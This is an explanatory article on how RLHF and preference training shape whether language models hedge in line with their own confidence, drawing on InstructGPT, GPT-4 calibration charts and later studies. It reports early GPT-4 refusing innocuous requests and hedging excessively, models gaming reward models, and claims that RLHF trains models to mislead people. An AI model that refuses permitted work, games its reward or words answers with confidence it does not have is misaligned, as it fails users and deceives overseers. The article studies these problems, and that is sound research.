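# Honesty trained as hedging style rather than faithful reporting of beliefs

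## Honest reports, hedges and preference training

Companies that build assistants on large language models want them to have an honest tone, sounding sure when they have good grounds for an answer and doubtful when they don't. One of their main tools is preference training, which is further training that moves a model towards the answers that people prefer, or that a model of people's judgements predicts they would prefer. A model can pick up hedging as a style this way, because the people judging see only the text of an answer. They cannot inspect the computation behind it, so they may reward a caveat or a confident manner whether or not it fits what that computation favoured.

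Suppose someone asks a model when Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine. The model could answer plainly, "1712". It could add a strengthener, which is wording that expresses certainty, as in "I'm certain that it was 1712." Or it could add a hedge, which is wording that expresses doubt, as in "I think it was 1712, but I'm not sure." A fact-checker would pass all three because the date is right. But their honesty depends on how consistently the model gives that date, which the fact-checker doesn't see. If the model answers 1712 nearly every time it is asked in a new conversation, the plain and strengthened answers are honest, and the hedge expresses a doubt that matches nothing in the model. If it answers 1712 half the time and 1698 or 1705 the other half, only the hedged answer is honest.

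Readers tend to take plain statements as confident, and models produce many of them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) counted the hedges that models added without being asked. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge, but only 2.1% used assertive wording, so the false confidence came almost entirely from plain statements. Models hedged more often when wrong (24.7% of answers) than when right (11.1%), but tone was still a weak guide to correctness. The AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer sounds surer than a wrong one (ties count half), was 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5.

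People, too, sometimes hedge for reasons other than doubt. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) survey why people express more or less confidence than they have. People strengthen a claim to persuade. They hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or teacher, and to limit the blame if they are wrong. Hedging words are also imprecise. People use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. A model that learns from human text learns all of these uses together.

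### Accuracy, calibration and faithfulness

Accuracy concerns the claim alone: 1712 is the right year or it isn't. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. A model's confidence is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

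ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 40 fall in a bin where both figures are 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Faithfulness compares the confidence an answer expresses with the model's own confidence, one answer at a time. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) turned this into a score in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They estimate each assertion's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. The score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and the model's own confidence. Suppose 11 of 20 fresh answers to the steam engine question agree on 1712, which puts the model's own confidence at 0.55. A plain "1712", read as fully confident, then scores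 0.55, and a hedged version that readers take to mean 60% scores 0.95. If all 20 answers agree, the plain version scores 1 and the hedged one drops to 0.6. The score penalizes needless doubt as much as missing doubt, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct date.

Any of these properties can hold without the others. A model that gives 1698 every time, without hedging, is faithful but wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. A model that gives the correct answer, 1712, half the time is accurate but unfaithful when it states that answer without hedging.

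A model can be well calibrated and still word its answers unfaithfully. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70%, gets 35 right, and words every reply as "The answer is X." Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the reader never learns of it. Stated confidence can also be calibrated but uninformative. For example, a model might say "I'm about 60% sure" of every answer and be right 60% of the time. If its internal confidence is 95% on half the questions and 25% on the other half, each of those statements misreports it. A model can also be faithful but badly calibrated, as when it says "about 90%" because nine in ten of its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly, on a subject where such answers are right half the time.

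Some evidence suggests that a model's wording loses information the model has. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, confidence signals extracted from models separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. That is well above the 0.56 for spontaneous hedges, though the comparison is rough because the 0.56 comes from different models and questions.

### Stand-ins for belief

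To test faithfulness, a researcher needs a measure of what the model itself favours. The simplest is the answer probability, the probability that the model's output layer gives to the tokens (word fragments) of an answer. It is exact and takes little compute, but it applies to only one wording of the answer. A low probability for "1712" may reflect competition from "in the year 1712" rather than doubt about the date. In a variant, the researcher asks the model whether its answer is true and measures the probability of the token for "true".

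Researchers estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by asking it the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often the answers agree. For their 2024 score, Yona and colleagues drew 20 extra answers per question and used Google's Gemini Ultra model to identify which ones contradicted the original. This method treats "1712" and "in 1712" as the same claim, so differences in phrasing don't matter. On 100 examples, the results had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. The estimate depends on how much randomness the researcher allows.

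A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes between question and answer. A researcher might train one to predict whether the answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the information affects the model's wording. Yona and colleagues also point out that probes for truth generalise poorly, so a probe that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

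Researchers do not agree that any of these is belief itself, and Ulmer and colleagues note that the field has no gold-standard method for measuring a language model's uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses "probabilistic beliefs" for what agreement among samples measures, while DeVilling holds that models have no beliefs, only "knowledge-like functional states". For most purposes, this dispute does not need to be settled. If a model gives five different dates when asked the same question repeatedly, but states each with certainty, its wording misleads the reader whether or not the variation reflects belief. The choice of measure matters more because the measures can disagree, so a finding that a model's tone is unfaithful always holds relative to one of them.

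### From ranked pairs to a reward

Preference training starts from a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book divides the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model, typically on examples of good answers, until it can respond to a user's question. Next, the model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, raters rank them, and the developers train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers, on the ranked pairs. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model.

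Honesty was not always an explicit aim of preference training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, states in a footnote that the work did not focus on it. There is still a good argument that models need roughly this kind of training to be honest about uncertainty. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg (2023) set it out at length in an essay. People who write example answers for a model to copy do not know which facts the model has learned. Writing "1712" for a model that has not learned the date trains it to make up dates, and writing "I don't know" for a model that has learned the date trains it to withhold information. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and guesses become rarer because most of them are wrong and receive low scores.

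That argument depends on scores that track the truth, and in RLHF they do so only indirectly, through several steps. Schulman acknowledged this in the talk, as The Decoder reported. The reward model predicts which of two answers is better but gives no useful signal of how much better or how correct it is. Raters may lack the information to check a claim, and they approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right". In the abstract of another talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), Schulman made a similar point: RLHF relies on one approximation after another, and any of them can move the outcome further from what the developers wanted. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted.

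### When confident wording pays

A short calculation shows how these scores affect tone. Suppose the model can word an answer confidently or with hedges, and the answer can be right or wrong. The table gives illustrative rewards for the four combinations.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | c1 = 1 | c0 = −4 |
| Hedged wording | h1 = 0.5 | h0 = −2 |

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Confident wording earns p × c1 + (1 − p) × c0 on average, and hedged wording earns p × h1 + (1 − p) × h0. The first is larger when

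p > (h0 − c0) / ((c1 − h1) + (h0 − c0)).

Here c1 − h1 is the reward lost by hedging when the answer is right, and h0 − c0 is the reward gained by hedging when it is wrong. With the values in the table these are 0.5 and 2, so the threshold is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. At p = 0.9, the average reward is 0.5 for confident wording and 0.25 for a hedge. At p = 0.6, the averages are −1 and −0.5. The best policy is to sound sure above 80% and hedge below it. The resulting tone gives the reader some information about p, though it doesn't distinguish 79% from 10%.

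Some recent training schemes use a special case of this rule, in which the model can answer or say "I don't know", which always earns 0. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer and −λ for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at λ / (1 + λ). This is one half for λ = 1 and about 99% for λ = 100, a setting the paper suggests for medical diagnosis. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, so the threshold is τ. At τ = 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper notes that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model can determine its own p. Goldberg also worries that a model trained with such rewards may learn to say "I don't know" too often.

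Both schemes need a grader who knows the right answer. If the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the reward cannot depend on correctness, so c1 and c0 become a single value c, and h1 and h0 become a single value h. Confident wording then earns c and hedged wording earns h, whatever the value of p. The threshold disappears because its denominator is now zero, leaving a fixed bonus for one tone or the other. If the bonus favours confidence, the best policy is to sound confident about every answer, both for a date the model produces every time and for one it produces one time in ten. If the bonus favours humility, the best policy is to hedge everything, including the boiling point of water.

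Most raters catch some errors, and this partial checking shifts the threshold, or removes it if the rater misses enough. With the values in the table, a trusting rater who spots a fraction d of the wrong answers and scores the rest as right lowers the threshold to 1 − 0.2/d. The threshold is 0.6 if the rater catches half the errors, and zero if the rater catches one in five, so that confident wording always wins. A suspicious rater, who recognises a fraction d of the right answers and scores the rest as wrong, raises the threshold to 0.8/d. Hedging then always wins if the rater misses at least one right answer in five, so even a rater who recognises 80% of right answers can train a model to hedge everything.

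Real training need not reach either extreme. Karpathy remarked that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the reward model. A drift towards one tone is therefore more likely than complete uniformity. Evidence of such effects also needs checking case by case. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, argued that RLHF can unintentionally train models to mislead people. A re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributed much of the evidence to probable bugs. It corrected them for one experiment and found no support for the original claims. It does not question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

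Preference training can encourage or discourage hedging. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, hedged too much after training that rewarded humility, but Ulmer and colleagues cite later work in which reward models scored hedged statements below plain ones.

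## InstructGPT and GPT-4: models rewarded for humility that hedged too much

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training, which followed the three steps of RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But while using the model, the researchers noticed that it could "overly hedge". It sometimes replied to a simple question that there was no one answer and gave several, even when one was fairly clear.

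### The cannonball and the pumpkin

For example, the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that there was no way to predict this accurately because too many factors were involved. It listed some of them, including the cannonball's density and its distance from the pumpkin on impact, which is always zero. It named likely outcomes only at the end, and these ranged from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to "completely obliterating it". The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. GPT-3 did worse, answering that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in.

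In another of their examples, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer, made up theories that "some experts believe", and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. Ouyang and colleagues class this as a different mistake, accepting a false premise, and suspect that the training data contained too few such questions. The answer is full of hedges, but none of them expresses the doubt that matters, which is whether there is any reason to eat socks.

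The researchers suspected that the model over-hedged partly because they had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may therefore have tended to reward outputs that hedge, and the reward model may have learned this tendency from their rankings.

Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether rewarding humility made the model hedge. They give only two answers, too few to show how often it hedged. They chose the questions to illustrate the model's mistakes, though they did not select among its answers. The two answers don't show which stage of training caused the hedging. The contractors also wrote the answers on which OpenAI first fine-tuned the model, and if they wrote humbly, the model could have learned to hedge before it received any reward. Researchers could test the effect of the reward by comparing how often the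 model hedged before and after reinforcement learning, or by training two models on rankings from raters with different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how instructions affect the raters' data and the model's behaviour.

The instructions printed in the paper don't settle the matter either. They are an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations, when raters prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, whereas during training they prioritized helpfulness. The excerpt doesn't mention rewarding humility, and one of its examples discourages a needless hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than reply "It's not totally clear."

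### How a mild preference can become a habit

The suspicion is plausible because reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If raters choose the hedged version of an answer over the plain one 60% of the time, the hedged version scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher.

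During reinforcement learning, the model earns this score minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty. If one ignores an extra term that preserves the model's skill at continuing ordinary text, the policy that earns the most on average satisfies

odds of hedging after training = odds before × e^(score difference / β).

With an illustrative β of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that hedged 10% of its answers before training would hedge about 87% afterwards. Even if raters preferred the hedged version only 55% of the time, the share would rise from 10% to about 45%. Training usually stops short of this optimum, so the real change would be smaller but in the same direction.

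The raters would have had trouble noticing the excess hedging, because they ranked four to nine answers to one prompt at a time, which doesn't show how often the model hedges across prompts. They also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. Thousands of rankings tend to average out individual quirks, but not a bias that all raters share, such as one that comes from their instructions.

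Ouyang and colleagues believed that adversarial data collection could "dramatically" reduce both mistakes. In this method, raters look for questions that bring out a model's worst behaviour, and the developers add the labelled results to the training data. This should work for the pumpkin question, since any rater can see that the hedge is needless. It's less promising when raters don't know the answer, because they can't tell a needless hedge from a justified one. OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, so the training data probably provided the least guidance about hedging on hard questions, where it matters most.

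### Truthful but uninformative

Honesty was one of the project's stated aims, but Ouyang and colleagues did not measure it. That would have required comparing the model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, and they considered the model a black box whose beliefs they could not infer. They measured truthfulness instead and acknowledged that their two measures captured only a small part of it.

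One measure was how often the model made up information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the user supplied. InstructGPT did so in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The other was TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to attract false answers. People rated the answers for truthfulness alone and for being both truthful and informative.

In one version of this test, the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" when it was not certain of the answer. The InstructGPT models then tended to give truthful but uninformative replies rather than confident falsehoods. GPT-3 was worse at this. The trained models thus made better use of permission to decline, which helps users who would otherwise receive a falsehood.

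This result doesn't show that the models declined for the right reason. "I have no comment" asserts nothing false, so a model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score for truthfulness. It would score poorly on informativeness, but a model that declines only some questions is harder to judge. It might decline a question because its own answers to it vary, or because the question resembles ones on which raters rewarded caution. To distinguish these reasons, a researcher would need to ask the model the same questions many times without the option to decline, then check whether it had declined the ones on which its answers disagreed.

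### GPT-4's hedges as a safeguard

By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was treating hedges as a safety measure. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. One of the risks is overreliance, in which users trust the model too much and miss its mistakes. GPT-4's mistakes were often more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because of its authoritative tone and partly because the mistakes could appear among accurate details. OpenAI listed "hedging language within the model" among the existing safeguards.

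The same discussion gives reasons to doubt that this safeguard worked. GPT-4 still tended to hedge, and OpenAI wrote that some of its early studies suggested hedging could itself encourage overreliance, because users come to trust a model that seems careful. Users might also pay less attention to hedges over time. The model was also not always accurate about its limits, as its made-up facts showed. The system card does not describe how the early studies were designed or give numerical results, so the effect on trust is best treated as a hypothesis.

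Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right and hedges at the rates that *Wrong with Confidence* found, 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Its hedged answers are then right about 64% of the time, and its unhedged answers about 83% of the time. The hedges carry some information, but a user who sees an unhedged answer can be only about three percentage points more confident in it than the model's average accuracy would justify. The rates come from other models, so this illustrates the risk of relying on missing hedges rather than estimating it for GPT-4.

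Some of the caution in early versions of GPT-4 concerned safety rather than doubt about facts. OpenAI reported that an early version refused innocuous requests and hedged excessively. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, it refused and warned about the dangers of smoking. The released version gave the same kind of warning but then suggested places to look. Neither warning was about uncertainty over where to find them. Early GPT-4 also used stock expressions of doubt where they did no good. When asked how to make a bomb, it began "There is no definitive answer" but still gave a general overview.

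OpenAI said that undesired behaviour could arise when its instructions to raters were underspecified. To correct the refusals, it added rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that classify an answer according to written rules, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. GPT-4 earned extra reward for refusing prompts known to ask for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe. OpenAI weighted these rewards to overcome "undesired preferences" in the reward model trained on human rankings.

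GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for hedging. The method is also harder to apply to factual doubt. A classifier can detect a request for a bomb recipe and a refusal from the text alone, but it would need a measure of the model's confidence to check whether "I think it was 1712" reflects how consistently the model gives that date.

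OpenAI's main test of GPT-4's truthfulness, TruthfulQA, did not measure hedging. The model's accuracy rose to around 60% after training to reduce made-up facts, from 30% for an earlier version. In the published examples, the model chooses from a list of possible answers, so it cannot express doubt. The GPT-4 report also charts calibration, but the chart compares the probabilities the model gives to multiple-choice options with their accuracy and does not cover how the model words its answers. Neither the report nor the InstructGPT paper checked whether the model's hedges matched its confidence.

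### Learning the forms of doubt and when to use them

In his 2023 talk, John Schulman, who worked on both models, traced made-up answers to two sources, according to The Decoder. Sometimes a model guesses wrong. At other times it continues a pattern it should break, by not expressing its uncertainty, not questioning a premise or building on a mistake it made earlier in the answer.

Schulman's remedy starts with training the model on example answers that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error. These examples teach the model how to do these things but not when. Reinforcement learning should then teach what he called the "behavioral boundaries", such as when to switch from a plain answer to a hedged one. The proposal assumes that the model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thought that language models did seem able to estimate this, at least for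 simple questions.

The pumpkin answer fits this account. InstructGPT had learned how to express doubt but did so in the wrong place, even after reinforcement learning, which should have corrected this. So dividing the task doesn't solve the problem by itself. For the model to hedge in the right places, the reward for hedging has to depend on whether the answer is right, as the earlier calculation of the reward threshold showed.

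A reward model trained on rankings captures this dependence poorly, because a trivial flaw that every rater notices can lower the reward more than a serious error that most of them miss. Raters notice a hedge more easily than an error in an obscure date.

The boundary is even harder to teach for long answers. Schulman pointed out that these usually mix correct and incorrect material, such as 100 lines of code with an error in one line. Other answers are misleading without being strictly false. If a program has one bug, a warning that "this code may contain errors" is true but of little use. The user needs to know which line is doubtful, and a single score for the whole program does little to teach the model to point it out.

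Schulman suggested that other AI models could help with the training, since raters were finding it hard to keep up. OpenAI had already done something similar for GPT-4 on tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote an answer, then listed any made-up claims in it. It rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times if problems remained. When a version passed, OpenAI paired it with the original and added the pair to the reward model's training data.

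This works because the checker can compare the answer with the supplied text, although the checker is still GPT-4 and can miss its own mistakes. Questions about the wider world have no such text, so OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and had people label more comparisons. That training still depended on people noticing the errors, and noticing that an answer is wrong doesn't show whether the model was unsure of it.

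### OpenAI's written rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes the behaviour OpenAI wants from its models, names expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. Like the GPT-4 system card, this gives hedges a practical purpose, but it leaves open how closely they should follow the model's own confidence.

The rule to express uncertainty ranks low in OpenAI's Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines the February 2025 version and lists "Express uncertainty" at the guideline level, whereas "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors are at the user level. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority since September 2025, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, or from the person using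 it, therefore override a guideline, so a company that wants its assistant to sound decisive has some room to ask for fewer hedges.

These documents show how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they aren't evidence that the models behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the rules as a target rather than a claim that the models already meet them. The company was still revising the rules in August 2026, when it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification about premises would apply to the 2022 sock answer.

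In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, and said the new version reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The company based the changes on user feedback and noted that such problems don't always show up in benchmarks. But users who report an annoying caveat usually can't tell whether the model's own confidence justified it.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and has low confidence in 20 of them. It hedges 50 answers, including 15 of the doubtful ones. An update then cuts the number of hedges to 20. If the update removes only needless hedges, the model still hedges 15 doubtful answers and leaves five unhedged. If it removes hedges evenly, the model hedges only six doubtful answers and leaves 14 unhedged. Either update would please users who had complained about caveats, but the second leaves nearly three times as many doubtful answers unhedged.

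## The GPT-4 calibration curve: what post-training does to answer probabilities

The GPT-4 report contains two calibration charts, one for the base model and one for the model after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base model's answer probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly, but they no longer did after post-training. RLHF can distort these probabilities even if the model can still report its doubts as well as before, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that RLHF made the model less honest, as some readers thought.

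### How to read the charts

OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter, A to D, rather than asking the model how sure it was. They sorted the options into bins by probability and plotted the share of options in each bin that were correct.

A perfectly calibrated model's bins lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals probability. Bins below the diagonal show overconfidence, such as when options given 80% probability are right only 65% of the time, and bins above it show underconfidence. The base model's bins followed the diagonal closely, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large.

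The ECE alone does not show how the probabilities changed. If a model has grounds for a 60/40 split between two of the four options on every question but gives them 73% and 27%, its ECE over all four options is about 0.07. A model that puts all its probability on one option every time, and is right 85% of the time, has an ECE of 0.075. The two values are nearly the same, even though only the first model still expresses some doubt.

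The ECE also depends on which answer options it includes. If it includes only the top option on each question, the ECEs of these imaginary models are 0.13 and 0.15. Researchers differ on this choice, so it is safer to compare ECEs within a study than between studies.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Base models owe their calibration to the way they learn. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that A is right on 60% of a certain kind of question and B on the other 40%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If it gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is

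−0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.6. The model does best by giving A the probability that A actually has.

Now suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is 0.52 if it says A 60% of the time and 0.6 if it always says A. The best policy is therefore to always say A, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

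RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this shift less extreme. As in the InstructGPT calculation, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of A by e^(reward difference / β). A's average reward exceeds B's by 0.2, so with an illustrative β of 0.33, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 2.75, and its probability from 60% to 73%.

This change is called sharpening, and it is easiest to describe using logits, the raw scores that a model computes for tokens and then converts into probabilities. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. For a 60/40 split, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Multiplying it by 2.5 gives 1.014, which corresponds to a 73/27 split. Dividing 1.014 by 2.5 restores the 60/40 split. The divisor, here 2.5, is called the temperature.

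If training multiplied every logit by 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly. But reward training may not scale every logit by the same factor. The table shows the effect of the same β of 0.33 on other starting points.

| Base model's probability for A | After reward training | After dividing the logits by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 70% |
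| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

The single temperature recovers most of the original probabilities but leaves the highest ones somewhat too low. The calculation assumes that graders recognise right answers. If they reward something else, such as a familiar-sounding name, training can also change which answer is most probable, and adjusting the temperature cannot reverse that change.

### One temperature for three sets of questions

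*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tried this repair at Anthropic the year before OpenAI published its charts. The paper mostly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters, but it also included a quick experiment on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. That model's answer probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, which did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

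Dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. If each evaluation had needed its own temperature, the fix would have required already knowing how accurate the model was on each set of questions. The researchers also point to earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model running at a lower temperature, as one would expect if RLHF had mostly sharpened the base model's predictions. But they warn that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

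Even base models are well calibrated only under favourable conditions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the answer options with their letters. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. When the models judged their own answers to open questions without worked examples in the prompt, the probability they gave to "true" was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration. GPT-4's ECE of 0.007 therefore describes a base model on lettered options and may not hold for other kinds of question.

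In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. On a story-completion task outside this training, the AUROC was only 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. Models can thus learn to predict which questions they can answer, but this ability may transfer poorly to other kinds of questions.

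### Giving the likelier answer every time

In comments on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, made the main objection to reading GPT-4's charts as evidence that the model lost honesty. Damien Laird, who blogs about forecasting, says the comments helped clear up his confusion about the charts.

Christiano imagined a model that considers A 80% likely and B 20% likely. He would want it to say A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than say B in one conversation out of five. A base model's probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, so with the right prompt they can serve as its confidence in each answer. After RLHF, they describe what the model will say, which training has optimised for high ratings, so one would expect nearly all the probability to go to the best answer. Christiano did not consider this lying, since a person trying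 to be helpful would do the same.

A weather forecaster who has to answer "Will it rain tomorrow?" with yes or no might say yes every time she puts the chance of rain at 80%. Someone who counted her answers on those days would find only yeses, even though she was never certain of rain.

If Christiano is right, measuring confidence by repeated sampling doesn't avoid the problem. A model that considers 1712 only 60% likely to be the date of Newcomen's engine might still give that date in 20 out of 20 conversations. The usual estimate of its intrinsic confidence would then be 100%.

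GPT-4 did not fit the extreme version of this account, in which the model puts all its probability on one option every time, because the finished model's chart had answers in the middle bins. Another commenter noticed that its calibration was much better between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%, and said that Christiano's explanation didn't account for this. Part of the difference may come from having four options. Suppose a model has grounds to give A 40% and the others 20% each. Sharpening by a factor of 2.5 raises A to 65%, which is 25 points too high. The other three fall to about 12%, only 8 points too low, because they split the loss. Errors at the low end of the chart are therefore smaller, though this may not explain all of the gap.

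Christiano also conceded that RLHF probably does not reward accurate probabilities even when a model has to state its uncertainty, because the learned reward makes poor quantitative trade-offs. He predicted that the base model and the finished model, if asked to express their uncertainty, would both do much worse than the base model's answer probabilities. He expected the finished model to do about as well as the base model at this task, or modestly better after careful training.

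### Asking the model how sure it is

If the objection is sound, a model whose answer probabilities have lost their calibration may still give a useful probability when asked. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Many assistants did not reveal their token probabilities, so in place of those probabilities the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer. For stated confidence, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

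Each cell below gives the ECE of the answer probability, followed by the ECE of the stated confidence.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
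| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though some of the differences were small. Having the model list four guesses with a probability for each usually improved calibration further on the harder sets. GPT-4's ECE fell to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA with this method. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first made no consistent difference.

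Stated confidence was not always better at picking out the right answers, even when it was better calibrated. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is surest about, averaged over different cut-offs. On TriviaQA, this score fell from 0.865 with answer probabilities to 0.793 with stated confidence for Llama, and from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1. A model can lower its ECE by stating confidence levels close to its average accuracy, even if those levels do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

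Adjusting the temperature improved calibration less for these models than for Anthropic's. It cut the ECE of GPT-4's answer probabilities on TruthfulQA only from 0.445 to 0.334. This may be because the probabilities were estimated from ten samples. When all ten agree, every other answer gets an estimated probability of zero, which no temperature can raise. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's underlying token probabilities couldn't be recalibrated.

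The study supports Christiano's main point, since the assistants could often express doubt that their repeated answers didn't show, but it doesn't establish where the stated figures come from. GPT-4 used less confident expressions on TruthfulQA than on the other sets, but this could be because the questions resembled well-known misconceptions rather than because its own answer was in doubt. Tian and colleagues also didn't ask base models for stated confidence, so they couldn't tell whether training had improved it or made it worse. They compared token probabilities in the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B and found that RLHF generally worsened their calibration, as the GPT-4 charts would suggest.

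### Which stage does the damage?

OpenAI's charts compare the model only before and after all of post-training, so they can't show how much of the loss of calibration came from reinforcement learning and how much from instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example instructions and answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the loss to both, but it cites the GPT-4 report for the claim.

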